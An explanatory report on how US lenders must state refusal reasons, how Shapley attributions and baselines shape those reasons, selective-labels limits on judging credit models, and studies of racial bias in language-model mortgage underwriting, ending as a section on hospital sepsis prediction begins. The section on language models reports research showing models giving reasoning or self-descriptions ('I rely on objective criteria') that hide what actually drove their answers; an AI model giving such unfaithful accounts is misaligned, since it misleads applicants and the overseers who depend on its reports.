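When an American lender refuses a loan, it must give the applicant the specific main reasons. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against unfair treatment in lending, and Regulation B, the detailed rules under it. A refused applicant often has nothing to examine except the lender's letter, so it is very important that the letter gives the real reasons.

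### What the letter must contain

A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* explains that this adverse action notice must give the reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the part of Regulation B that rejects some reasons as too vague, including "internal standards or policies" and the bare fact that an applicant's score was too low.

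The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, publishes the official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*. The commentary requires a lender's reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. It sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

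The commentary requires lenders to explain much less. A lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the lender must give "age of automobile" as a reason in the letter, even if the applicant can't see what that has to do with repaying a loan. In the terms used earlier, the reason must be faithful but need not be plausible.

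Credit bureaus supply a list of key factors with each credit score, and the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires lenders to pass this list on. Copying it into a refusal letter doesn't satisfy the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), because the list explains the bureau's score and not the lender's decision.

### From a score to four reasons

With a machine-learning model, the route from an application to a letter usually runs like this:

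1. The lender turns records into variables. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) gives the example of a year of bank transactions, which might become average income, how much income varies, regular commitments, the number of overdrafts and the money usually left at the end of a month.
2. The model compares these variables with those of past borrowers who repaid or defaulted, and produces a score. The lender refuses applicants below a pass mark.
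3. Software divides the gap between the applicant's score and some baseline score among the variables. This is *feature attribution*.
4. The lender groups related variables and gives each group a phrase, such as "frequent overdrafts".
5. The groups that cost the applicant the most points go into the letter.

The main reason a lender gives for refusing credit can depend on how it groups the variables. Suppose an applicant loses 3 points on each of three overdraft variables and 5 points for a short credit history. The main reason is the short history if the lender ranks each variable separately, but overdrafts, at 9 points in total, if it groups the variables first.

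A traditional scorecard adds up points for each factor, so a lender can use subtraction to find how much each one lowered an applicant's score. This is harder with a machine-learning model, because the effect of one variable can depend on the others. A common solution is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lenders can use it to divide the gap between an applicant's score and a reference score among the model's variables.

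The calculation starts from a baseline applicant and switches the variables, one at a time, to the real applicant's values. Suppose the baseline applicant scores 60. Switching only credit use lowers the score to 50, switching only credit history lowers it to 55, and switching both lowers it to 35. The total loss is 25 points, but each variable's share depends on the order:

| Order of switching | Loss from credit use | Loss from credit history |
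|---|---|---|
| Credit use first | 10 | 15 |
| Credit history first | 20 | 5 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 15 | 10 |

Averaging over both orders gives 15 points to credit use and 10 to history, which add up to the full 25. For n variables, the Shapley value of variable i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S is a set of variables already switched, |S| is the number of variables in it, and v(S) is the score at that point. The sum runs over every set that leaves out i. With 20 variables the model has to score 1,048,576 combinations, so software usually takes a sample or uses a shortcut designed for one type of model.

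The formula doesn't specify what value a variable should have before it is switched. One approach uses the baseline value regardless of the applicant's other values. This can create people who don't exist, such as a 20-year-old with 15 years of credit history, and the model's scores for them may mean little. The other approach uses values that are likely given the variables already switched. This keeps the combinations realistic but can attribute lost points to a variable the model never used. Suppose a model scores only income, and the applicant's postcode perfectly predicts income. Knowing either one is then enough to determine the score, so the method attributes half of the lost points to each. A letter that listed the postcode would break the commentary's rule that reasons relate only to factors "actually scored".

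### One refusal, two main reasons

The choice of baseline matters even for the simplest model. Suppose a score loses 1 point for every 10% of available credit an applicant uses and gains 2 points for every year of credit history. The applicant uses 70% of the available credit and has 3 years of history.

| | Credit used | Years of history | Score | Applicant's loss from credit use | Applicant's loss from short history |
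|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 70% | 3 | −1 | | |
| Average applicant | 30% | 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Typical approved applicant | 50% | 8 | 11 | 2 | 10 |

The main reason for the low score is credit use when the applicant is compared with the average applicant, but short history, by a wide margin, when the comparison is with a typical approved applicant. Both calculations are correct. This score is a plain sum, so the order of switching doesn't matter and the figures in the table are exact Shapley values.

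Under the commentary to Regulation B, a lender may compare the applicant with either the average of all applicants or applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. If the pass mark here is 10, the typical approved applicant is in the second group, so the lender may use either baseline. With only two factors, the letter would list both anyway. But a real model may have dozens of factors for four places in the letter, and then the choice of baseline can determine which ones the applicant is told about.

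The two answers also suggest different plans. An applicant who reads "credit use" will probably pay down a card. But paying it off would raise the score only from −1 to 6, and the lender would refuse again. Someone who left the balance alone would need another five and a half years of history to pass. Paying it off and waiting two years would also be enough, though the applicant couldn't learn that from either reason alone. A refused applicant wants to know what kept them from getting the loan, and the comparison with approved applicants seems closer to answering that.

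### How often the methods disagree

Lenders can also choose between attribution methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues compared six of them in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), on four datasets that included one of German loan applicants. One of their measures is the share of top factors that two methods have in common:

agreement = (factors in both top-k lists) / k

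If two methods each pick four reasons and share two, their agreement is 0.5. Stricter measures also require the shared reasons to be in the same order or to push the score in the same direction. The methods often disagreed on all of these measures. Of the 25 data scientists the researchers interviewed, 21 had run into such disagreements. Most had no principled way to resolve them and used a favourite method or chose whichever result looked right, which favours plausible explanations.

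This doesn't make every attribution arbitrary. Some methods measure different things, as with the two baselines, so they can disagree without either being wrong. A 2022 study of consumer lending by the research group FinRegLab and Stanford researchers found that some tools identified factors that drove a model's predictions, although no tool was best on every test.

A lender can check whether a reason is faithful to the model without deciding which attribution method is best. The reason has to name a factor the model used, and the lender has to calculate it from the same data and model version that produced the refusal. If the lender resets that factor to its baseline and changes nothing else, the score should rise, and by more than it would for a factor not listed in the refusal letter. Running the attribution again should give the same reasons, but it may not if the software uses a random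 sample.

This counterfactual test fails when either of two factors would have been enough for a refusal. If an applicant has both a bankruptcy and a recent default, for example, removing one doesn't change the decision, so neither would count as a reason under the test. A lender therefore also has to try changing factors together. Under Regulation B, when a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must give that fact in the letter.

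### When a language model writes the reasons

Banks now use AI to score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). A loan memo is the written case for or against a loan that a banker reads before deciding. A language model can write a loan memo or a refusal letter in seconds. The danger is that it can write a convincing account of a score it had no part in computing.

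The severity of this problem depends on what the lender gives the language model. If the model receives the four top factors and is asked only to word them clearly, software can check that the letter contains those four and no others. If it receives only the application and the word "refused", it has to guess the reasons. In the example above, the applicant is using 70% of their credit, which is a common reason for refusal, so the model might well give high credit use as the main reason. If the lender compares applicants with those who just passed, the main reason was actually short history, but the letter would read as well as a correct one.

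Sometimes the language model also makes the recommendation, so it is explaining its own output, but the explanation may still be unfaithful. The nearest evidence comes from outside lending. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note pointing to a particular answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, and answering multiple-choice questions is different from assessing loan applications. But a similar failure in lending would be serious, because an applicant's address might sway the model's recommendation while its memo discusses cash flow instead.

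A lender could test for this the way researchers tested driving models. It could keep the application the same, swap in a different list of top factors, and see whether the letter changes to match. If the model makes recommendations, the lender could change the address on the application and see whether the recommendation changes while the stated reasons stay the same. A compliance officer who only reads finished letters would miss both problems.

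### US law after the withdrawn circulars

The CFPB explained how it reads the law on lenders' use of algorithms in two circulars. In Circular 2022-03, it said lenders may not use a complex algorithm if they then can't give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. In Circular 2023-03, it added that ticking the nearest reason on the regulator's sample form is not enough if that wasn't the actual reason. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

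The withdrawal did not change the Act, Regulation B or the commentary on accurate reasons, none of which makes an exception for models that are hard to explain. The notice withdrew 67 documents at once, and the consumer-law group NCLC points out that it did not question the content or conclusions of any of them. The bureau's stated policy was to stop issuing guidance in general. A lender that can't work out why its model refused someone still can't write a lawful letter, but the bureau no longer says so explicitly.

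An applicant's federal rights also depend on where the data came from. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that someone refused credit over their rental history has different rights depending on how the lender obtained the record. If the lender relied on information from outside its own files and the application, the FCRA requires additional disclosure.

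Colorado goes further from 1 January 2027. In May 2026, the state replaced its broad 2024 AI law, which had not yet taken effect, with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. The new law covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions, including those about loans. Within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, the company must describe in plain language what it decided and what role the system played. The person can ask which system it was, who developed it, and what types of personal data it used and from which sources. They can also have wrong data corrected and ask for a human review, which the company must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

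The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) revived the main point of the withdrawn federal circular. Under the draft, a company that can't accurately explain the principal reasons for an unfavourable decision does not comply. If the reason was a score, the company would have to disclose the score and the data behind it. A lender that sends the federal notice when it refuses a loan would not have to repeat its reasons, but it would have to add the information about the system and the applicant's rights. The requirement for accurate reasons therefore matters most where federal law requires no notice. The draft's example is a bank that sends a credit card debt to collections because a system inferred from the customer's location, credit score and payment history that they were unlikely to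 pay.

The department has since adopted final rules. They expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection and set out when a company may decline a human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, had asked the department on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to give businesses at least twelve months to comply. The Attorney General, who alone can enforce these duties, had promised only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw replied that this promise was not binding.

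The Colorado law excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise or draft material for human review, so it may not cover a language model that condenses a loan file into a memo. Yet what the memo includes and omits can shape the decision. The law does apply if the memo contains a score or recommendation that materially influences the outcome.

California's rules for automated decisions take effect on the same day but cover fewer systems. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the rules apply only when a system substantially replaces human judgment. A bank can avoid them if an employee understands the output, weighs it with other information and has the authority to decide differently. When the rules apply, they are stronger than Colorado's in one respect, because the business generally has to offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can overturn the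 decision.

### The right to an explanation in the EU

In the European Union, the main right comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

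The court decided that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. For the applicant in the example above, such a counterfactual explanation might be "with no card debt and five years of history, you would have passed". This does not require choosing a baseline, because it refers only to the pass mark. But it is ambiguous in another way, because eight and a half years of history with the same debt would also have been enough.

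A company can't refuse to explain a credit decision simply by calling its model a trade secret. It has to give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the applicant's interest in an explanation.

The EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 postpone the rules for credit scoring and similar uses to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it depends on their definition of high-risk, so in practice it will probably start with them. The right could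 help people whom the GDPR leaves out, because it also covers decisions that aren't fully automated.

### Reasons as a way to contest a decision

A good reply to much of this criticism is that a reason can be useful without proving that the decision was sound, because it lets the applicant look for a mistake. Suppose a letter gives "delinquent accounts" as the reason. The lender may have no cause to doubt its records, but the applicant knows whether the unpaid account is theirs or belongs to someone with the same name. No test of the model's overall reliability would find that error, but the applicant can find it from a short, clumsy letter as easily as from an elegant one.

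To contest a refusal, an applicant needs a fairly specific reason from the lender. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed on Colorado's draft rules, argues that an invitation to appeal is not enough unless people can find out what the decision was based on, look into possible errors and raise an objection that matters. A list of the types of data used, such as "credit history" and "employment records", doesn't tell an applicant which of them to check.

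The reasons a lender gives also have to be the ones that actually led to the refusal, or applicants may check the wrong part of their file. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of a lender's 1,000 refusals rest on a mistake in the applicant's file, and that a quarter of all its letters name the wrong main factor. About 10 of those 40 people would then check a record that was never the problem, find it correct, and probably give up. A well-written letter could make this worse by making them less likely to doubt it.

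Human review is another safeguard, if the reviewer does more than read the model's account. Colorado's definition requires a trained person who has the authority to change the decision, considers the primary evidence, and "does not default to the system output". A reviewer who sees only a persuasive memo would not meet that standard. The comment on the draft rules therefore also proposes that companies record what their reviewers considered.

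Contesting a refusal is mostly a way to correct the facts it was based on. An applicant can show that the lender recorded the wrong income, but not that the model gives income too much weight, because checking the weights requires repayment records from thousands of borrowers, which no applicant has. Colorado's right to correction also expressly excludes predictions and scores.

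## Whether automated lending decisions are accurate and fair

A lender can check a credit model only against the repayment records of people it lent to. It can count the approved borrowers who default, but it never learns which refused applicants would have repaid.

Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail. If a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have come back to court.

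### What the records leave out

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The lender approves 600, of whom 30 (5%) default, and refuses the other 400. The table shows two possibilities for the refused applicants, assuming a repaid loan earns the lender $1,000 and a default costs it $5,000. A decision counts as correct if the lender approved someone who repaid or refused someone who would have defaulted.

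| | If 10% of the refused would have defaulted | If 40% would have |
|---|---|---|
| Refused applicants who would have repaid | 360 | 240 |
| Correct decisions out of 1,000 | 610 | 730 |
| Result of lending to all 400 | $160,000 profit | $560,000 loss |

The lender's records look the same in both cases, with 600 loans and 30 defaults. The lender could truthfully report that 95% of its borrowers repaid, but it couldn't tell whether it had wrongly turned away 360 people or 240.

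A lender can reasonably refuse an applicant who would have repaid. With these figures, the break-even default rate is one in six. If 40% of the refused applicants would have defaulted and the lender could not tell them apart, it was right to refuse them all, even though 240 would have repaid. If only 10% would have defaulted, it should have lent to all of them.

Real lenders can know even less. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses records from LendingClub, an American online lender, which received 390,644 applications in 2012 and issued 53,367 loans. Of those loans, 8,644 (16%) defaulted. Without assumptions about the rejected applicants, lending to everyone could have produced a default rate anywhere from 2% to 89%.

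An analyst can narrow part of that range by comparing rejected applicants with borrowers who had similar credit scores. This works for the roughly 133,000 who met LendingClub's minimum score of 660 that year. The other 204,000 had a lower score or none on record. LendingClub made no loans to people like them, so any estimate of how they would have repaid is extrapolation.

Selective labels can also hide unfairness. Suppose a lender refuses 200 people from each of two groups, and 5% of approved borrowers in each group default. The model looks equally accurate for both groups. But if 10% of the refused applicants in the first group and 40% in the second would have defaulted, the lender has turned away 180 people who would have repaid from the first group and 120 from the second.

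*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) uses consumer loan applications to compare tests on all applicants with tests on funded applicants alone. Disadvantaged regions accounted for 21.7% of applications but only 19.7% of funded loans. The researchers simulated which applications received funding and which borrowers defaulted, so that they had an outcome for every applicant. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites this study among the evidence that testing on approved applicants alone systematically misrepresents a model's accuracy and fairness.

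### Learning about refused applicants

The most direct remedy is to approve at random a few applicants whom the model would refuse. *Fair Classification with Partial Feedback* (2024) proposes a version of this approach. In the example above, the lender might pick 40 of the 400 refused applicants. If 4 of them default, the 95% confidence interval for the whole refused group's default rate runs from about 3% to 24%. If 16 default, it runs from about 25% to 57%, so even this small sample would distinguish the two cases.

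The sample is too small to assess fairness, though. If 10 of the 40 borrowers belong to a minority group and one of them defaults, the interval for that group's default rate runs from near 0% to 45%. The experiment would also lose the lender $56,000 and leave 16 people with a default on their credit records if 40% of the borrowers defaulted.

Another remedy is to compare loan officers who differ in strictness. Suppose a bank assigns applications to officers at random. For every 1,000 applications, a strict officer approves 500, of which 20 default, and a lenient one approves 700, of which 40 default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, the 200 extra loans led to 20 extra defaults, so about 10% of these borderline applicants default. The bank learns nothing from this comparison about the 300 applicants both officers would refuse.

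*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses this idea to train models. The paper tests the method on 10,459 approved home loan applications with known outcomes, hiding some of the outcomes from the model. A version that only estimates a range for each applicant's risk tended to be more stable than one that needs an exact figure. But the method needs several decision-makers, and a bank that replaces its officers with one model and one pass mark loses the variation that made the comparison possible.

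Lenders can also check whether refused applicants repaid loans from other companies, because credit bureaus record loans from many lenders. Suppose 150 of the 400 got a similar loan elsewhere and 12 of them, or 8%, defaulted. That rate may not apply to all 400, because another lender chose those 150, perhaps because it knew something good about them, and its loans may have had different terms. The other 250 got no loan, so the default rate for all 400 could be anywhere from 3% to 66%, depending on how many of the 250 would have repaid.

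### Approving more people at the same risk

The main argument for machine learning in lending is that it finds good borrowers whom older methods miss. Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, makes this argument in *Responsible innovation and financial inclusion*. By drawing on more data, AI could help lenders recognise people who have little or no credit history but enough cash flow to repay a loan. Bowman also acknowledges that using AI in credit decisions raises harder legal questions than other uses do. The speech includes no figures for how many more people would get credit.

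Upstart, an online lender, assesses applicants with a machine learning model that uses data on education and employment. In 2019, the CFPB reported results from Upstart showing that the model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional model would have, with average interest rates 16% lower. The traditional model was hypothetical and did not use the education and employment data, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from machine learning and how much from the extra data.

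Selective labels also make such claims hard to test on past records. Suppose that in the example above a new model would approve 650 people instead of 600, and its developer expects the default rate to stay at 5%. The lender had already approved 540 of the 650, and 22 of them defaulted. The other 110 are the reason for adopting the model, but the lender had refused them, so its records don't show whether they would have repaid. The overall default rate will stay within 5% only if no more than 10 of the 110, or about 9%, default. If 22 of them default, the overall rate will be 6.8%.

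A convincing test would be prospective. The lender would give loans to a random share of the newly approved applicants, on the same terms as other borrowers, and wait long enough to see who repaid. Showing that a model ranks past borrowers better is useful but doesn't replace this test.

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared how well models rank applicants by default risk, using 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2% defaulted within twelve months. A logistic regression, which is close to a traditional scorecard, ranked a defaulter as riskier than a non-defaulter about 73% of the time (AUC 0.734). A neural network did so about 79% of the time (AUC 0.792). These figures probably describe only applicants who received loans, since nobody else could default.

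The neural network was more accurate than the logistic regression, but its approvals were less equal across groups. Alcarva reports the *disparate-impact ratio*, which is usually one group's approval rate divided by another's. For a marginalised group defined by ethnicity and social position, the ratio was 0.67 with the logistic regression and 0.58 with the neural network. If the lender approved 60% of other applicants, it would approve about 40% of this group with the logistic regression and 35% with the neural network. Neither model used ethnicity or other sensitive attributes as inputs.

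Training the model to reduce the gap lowered its accuracy only slightly. One method, adversarial debiasing, trains the model so that a second model cannot predict an applicant's group from its scores. It raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, making the model more accurate than the logistic regression, with a smaller gap. The data come from a single lender, but they show that a lender does not always have to choose between accuracy and equal approval rates.

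### Unequal outcomes and unequal treatment

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of a characteristic such as race or sex. *Disparate impact* means using a neutral rule that excludes one group much more than another without sufficient justification. Courts usually consider a disparate impact claim in three steps. The claimant shows that a specific practice causes the disparity. The lender then shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would meet that need. Alcarva's debiased model could matter in the last step as an example of such a practice.

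*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) cites federal data showing that lenders refused 16.6% of Black applicants and 5.8% of non-Hispanic white applicants for one common type of home loan in 2023. The two groups may differ in income, debt and credit history, partly because of past discrimination, so the difference in refusal rates alone does not prove that lenders discriminated.

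Researchers dispute how much of the gap remains after accounting for such differences. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, finds that observable risk explains most of the gap, leaving 1 to 2 percentage points. Its comparison includes the recommendations of government automated underwriting systems, which do not receive the applicant's race. These systems were also less likely to approve minority applicants. The paper attributes at least part of the remaining gap to risk factors missing from its data.

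*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* finds that minority applicants had less access to loans than otherwise identical white applicants, even with the same bank and loan officer. Automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access but slightly larger gaps in cost, so it could look less fair when judged by prices than by approvals. These associations may not show the effect of automation itself, because lenders that automate may differ from others in other ways.

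### Language models as mortgage underwriters

Lenders train ordinary credit models on repayment records, whereas a general-purpose language model has learned from text, including text that reflects past discrimination. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of how such models handle loan applications. The researchers made six versions of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022, labelling the applicant Black or white and assigning a credit score of 640, 715 or 790. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each version and at what interest rate.

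The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants with otherwise identical applications, about the same effect as a credit score 120 points lower. The model also suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. The gaps were larger for people with weaker credit. For an applicant with a score of 654 and an average loan, being labelled Black added about $35,700 in interest over 30 years.

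When researchers asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate in evaluating loan applications, it answered, "I rely on objective criteria and general principles of finance". A bank that trusted this fluent answer would have been wrong about the model's decisions. A counterfactual test, which changed only the race on the application, revealed the discrimination.

When Bowen and colleagues told the model to "use no bias", the gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in rates fell from 0.35 points to 0.14. Telling it to comply with fair lending laws removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap.

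The July 2024 version of the paper also reports that the model's approvals matched those of real lenders 92.3% of the time. This is weak evidence of accuracy. The lenders had approved 92% of these applications, so a model that approved everyone would have matched them about as often.

The 2025 revision, *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues), compares eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. All eight suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants, but the approval gap varied more between models. Meta's Llama 3 models approved almost everyone, which left little room for a gap. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus often declined to answer when the applicant was Black, and its answers showed an approval gap of 9.8 points.

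Real lenders would rarely give a model the applicant's race, so the revision also tested less direct signals. Names that most Americans associate with Black people lowered approvals by 1.3 points and raised interest rates by 0.10 points. Interest rates also rose by 0.06 points when the applicant was moved from the city with the smallest Black population share in the state to the one with the largest. These effects are much smaller than that of stating race, but the bank can't remove them by deleting a single field.

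The revision also compares interest rates with later repayment for 1,000 approved loans. Black and white borrowers fell behind on payments about equally often, so the higher interest rates the model suggested when given the borrower's race do not seem to reflect a higher risk. But this result covers only people who got a loan, so it can't show whether refused applicants from the two groups would have repaid equally well.

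Agarwal and colleagues ran a similar test in November 2026, varying neighbourhoods instead of names. They started with 8,373 real applications from areas with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. They made a second version of each, replacing the area's figures with those of a mostly white area in the same metropolitan region with a similar income level. They left income, debt and loan details unchanged. The prompt stated the area's minority share as a percentage, which is a more explicit signal than an address.

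The researchers tested four small open models, including one adapted for finance. Three refused the minority-area version of a loan application clearly more often than the white-area version. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the minority-area versions and 34.0% of the white-area versions. Mistral-7B had almost no gap in its decisions. The table shows the average gap in refusals for the other three models, in percentage points, with and without an added instruction.

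| Model | No added instruction | Told to ignore the neighbourhood | Told to act as a fair-lending examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama-Open-Finance-8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

No instruction helped all the models. A general request to be fair and follow the law increased Qwen's gap to 6.8 points. The stated reasons for refusal also differed. The finance model cited credit history more often in minority areas, although the prompt contained no information about it. Mistral's decisions were nearly equal, but it gave "other" as a reason in 51.3% of refusals for Hispanic areas in New York, compared with 7.7% for the matching white-area versions.

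The newer study used different models, a different racial signal and differently worded instructions, so it does not show that Bowen and colleagues were wrong about GPT-4 Turbo. Agarwal and colleagues also used a chat format that most of their models were not trained on, which may have made the instructions less effective. Their prompts left out credit scores and savings, so the models may have relied on the neighbourhood more than they would with a full application.

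The four models have only seven or eight billion parameters, and those in the earlier study date from 2023 and 2024. Neither study tested the much stronger models that banks can buy today, so the gaps in current products may differ in size. Both studies show that a bank has to test the specific model and prompt it plans to use, because an instruction that removes a gap in one model can widen it in another.

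### Apple Card and Earnest

Two investigations of real lenders reached opposite results. In November 2019, the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained publicly that Apple Card had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Others reported similar experiences, and many concluded that the algorithm discriminated against women. New York's Department of Financial Services began investigating Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

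The department reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination. It had analysed data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and found that men and women with similar credit characteristics generally got similar results. The bank could point to factors such as credit scores, debts and missed payments to explain its decisions about the people who had complained. Couples who share their money can still have very different credit records, for example if one is only an authorised user of the other's card.

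The department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. The complaints had spread partly because staff couldn't explain the decisions. But how well a lender explains its decisions doesn't show whether it discriminates. Settling that took a statistical comparison of all the applicants, because a few striking stories weren't enough. The comparison found that similar men and women got similar limits, but showing that the limits were accurate would require data on repayment.

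Earnest, a student loan company, agreed in July 2025 to pay $2.5 million to settle with the Massachusetts attorney general. Among other things, the attorney general objected to Earnest's use of the average default rate at an applicant's college in scoring applications. Two graduates with the same income and debts could get different scores because of how other people from their colleges had repaid. According to the attorney general, using this rate put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage in both approvals and loan terms.

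The attorney general also alleged that Earnest had automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and failed to test its models for unfair effects. The settlement requires the company to set up such testing and keep written policies for its use of AI. Because Earnest settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

New York compared outcomes for similar applicants, while Massachusetts focused on the model's inputs and the checks the company had failed to make. A comparison like New York's misses the disparity caused by an input like the college default rate if the analyst treats that rate as a legitimate credit characteristic and compares only applicants who have the same one.

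### Supervision of banks

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which oversees national banks, issued guidance on banks' use of mathematical models in general. They advised banks to check that a model's design makes sense, monitor the model in use, compare its predictions with what happened, and have people who did not build it review it. For credit models, selective labels limit the comparison with actual results, because a bank can't observe whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

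Supervisors have been applying existing rules to AI instead of writing new ones, according to *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026). In routine examinations, the Federal Reserve and the OCC ask banks where they use AI in higher-risk areas such as lending, how people oversee it, and whether they can shut it down. They also ask about outside suppliers and their subcontractors. In April 2026, Bowman questioned whether the existing guidance was "fit for the future". By November, the OCC was giving its examiners a framework for reviewing AI, according to PYMNTS.

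Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy many mortgages, also now require lenders to document and oversee their AI systems. Agarwal and colleagues warn that these requirements mainly involve monitoring outcomes, which would miss a model like Mistral that makes almost equal decisions across groups but gives one group vaguer reasons.

Supervisors at the Federal Reserve emphasise different effects of using new kinds of data. Bowman presents the data as a way to reach people with thin credit files. Governor Michael Barr warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records can act as proxies for characteristics that lenders are not allowed to use, according to PYMNTS. Both can be right about the same record, because regular rent payments may be good evidence that someone will repay a loan, while landlords who report those payments may be more common in some neighbourhoods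 than in others.

A lender can test whether to use rent records by training the model with and without them. If the records improve predictions within each group and raise approvals for both, they probably measure the ability to repay. If they barely improve accuracy but widen the gap in approvals between the groups, the lender has a good reason to leave them out. The results would still be most reliable for the kinds of people the lender had already approved.

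Federal pressure on lenders to run such tests has weakened. The OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact in July 2025, and in November the CFPB proposed removing disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, which would leave the regulation focused on disparate treatment. A model that uses a close proxy for an applicant's race, but not race itself, could then be much harder to challenge under that regulation unless someone showed that the lender chose the proxy to discriminate.

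Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under other laws. In 2015, the Supreme Court allowed such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages but not credit cards or most student loans. States can also enforce their own consumer-protection and civil-rights laws, so a nationwide lender may have to test its models for disparate impact even if its federal examiner no longer asks for the results.

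## Prediction tools in emergency departments

Many hospitals run software that estimates how likely each patient is to become critically ill. Most of these tools show staff a score or an alert with little or no text, so good writing can't make them seem more accurate than they are. The tools are easier to check than a credit model, because a hospital usually finds out what happened even to patients rated low-risk.

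Evidence for a prediction tool comes in stages. The developer first measures its accuracy on old records, often from the hospitals that supplied the data to build it. External validation tests it on records from other places or times, and prospective evaluation measures its results while staff are using it. The last stage tests whether patients do better because of it. A tool can do well at one stage but not at the next, as happened with a widely used model for predicting sepsis.

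### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection in which organs begin to fail. It is hard to recognise while it is developing. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that calculates a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, which measures how well the score separates patients with sepsis from those without.

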